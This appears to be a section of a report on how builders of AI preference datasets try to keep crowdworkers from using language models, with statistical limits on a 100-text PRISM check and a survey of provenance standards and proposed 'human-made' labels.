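Dataset builders have dealt with this problem since ChatGPT's first months. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a volunteer project that banned contributors who posted ChatGPT's answers. The project also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". According to the paper, these measures couldn't remove all the model-written text.

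*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports the most informative check. The researchers asked participants on Prolific not to use language models and warned that they wouldn't pay anyone who did, but they had no technical way to prevent it. One researcher then read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that people had written all of them. A detector could process only the 46 texts longer than 50 words, and it gave 35 of them a 1% or lower probability of being AI-generated. A second researcher read the other 11 and judged that people had written those too.

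Finding no model-written texts among 100 gives a 95% upper limit of 3.0% on their share of the dataset, if the readers would have recognised every one. If they would have recognised only half, the limit is 5.9%. The paper doesn't report testing how well its readers recognise model-written text. The sample also had only 25 of each of four kinds of text. For written feedback, the kind most like a rationale, zero out of 25 gives an upper limit of 11% even with perfect readers. So the check is good evidence against widespread model use in late 2023, but it can't show that the feedback meets a 5% tolerance.

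Other projects describe what they did to prevent model use but don't appear to estimate how much remained. Wang and colleagues write that both HelpSteer3 vendors took "several measures" to stop raters from using language models, but that statement doesn't list them. Community Alignment required a written reason for 28% of choices in the main phase. Its organisers removed more than 350 raters for failing various checks, some of them for pasting feedback or for suspected AI use.

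*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, forbade AI use, blocked known browser agents and excluded an answer if the participant had copied text from that item. It, too, acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use completely. A participant can photograph the screen with a phone, for example.

### Standards for human origin

No published standard appears to certify that people made the labels in a preference dataset. The nearest ones cover documentation, such as the data provenance standards that the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, published in 2024. These record where a dataset came from, how it was made and whether others may legally use it, according to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024). CMSWire reports that version 1.0.0 has 22 fields. A committee at OASIS, a standards organisation,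 now works on the standards, as its co-chair Lisa Bobbit explains in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*.

According to CMSWire, the draft standards included a field for the generation method, with "machine-generated" as one example value. A vendor could enter "human annotation", but the entry would be only as reliable as the vendor's knowledge of its raters. The entry would be more useful if the vendor also had to report the unit, the estimate of α, its upper limit and the date of the reference corpora.

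In *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification, Strengthening Leadership in Responsible AI Data* (2026), a data vendor announced that it had met an international standard for managing AI systems. The standard covers how a company governs its work, so the certificate doesn't show who wrote a particular rationale. C2PA, an industry coalition, has a standard for media files that can record whether each edit involved AI. A rating website could keep a similar record of activity on its own pages, but it wouldn't show whether a rater had read a chatbot's verdict on another device.

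People have also tried to label human work directly. PhotoWorkout's *Eight Organizations Race to Create a Universal ‘AI-Free’ Logo for Creative Work* describes competing logos with conflicting definitions. Williams (2025) proposed an internet standard with a "Human-Generated Content" tag, in a draft set to expire in December 2025. The draft reserved the tag for work made entirely without AI assistance, so a rationale that a chatbot had only proofread wouldn't qualify. The tag could carry a cryptographic signature, which would prove who made the claim but not that it was true.
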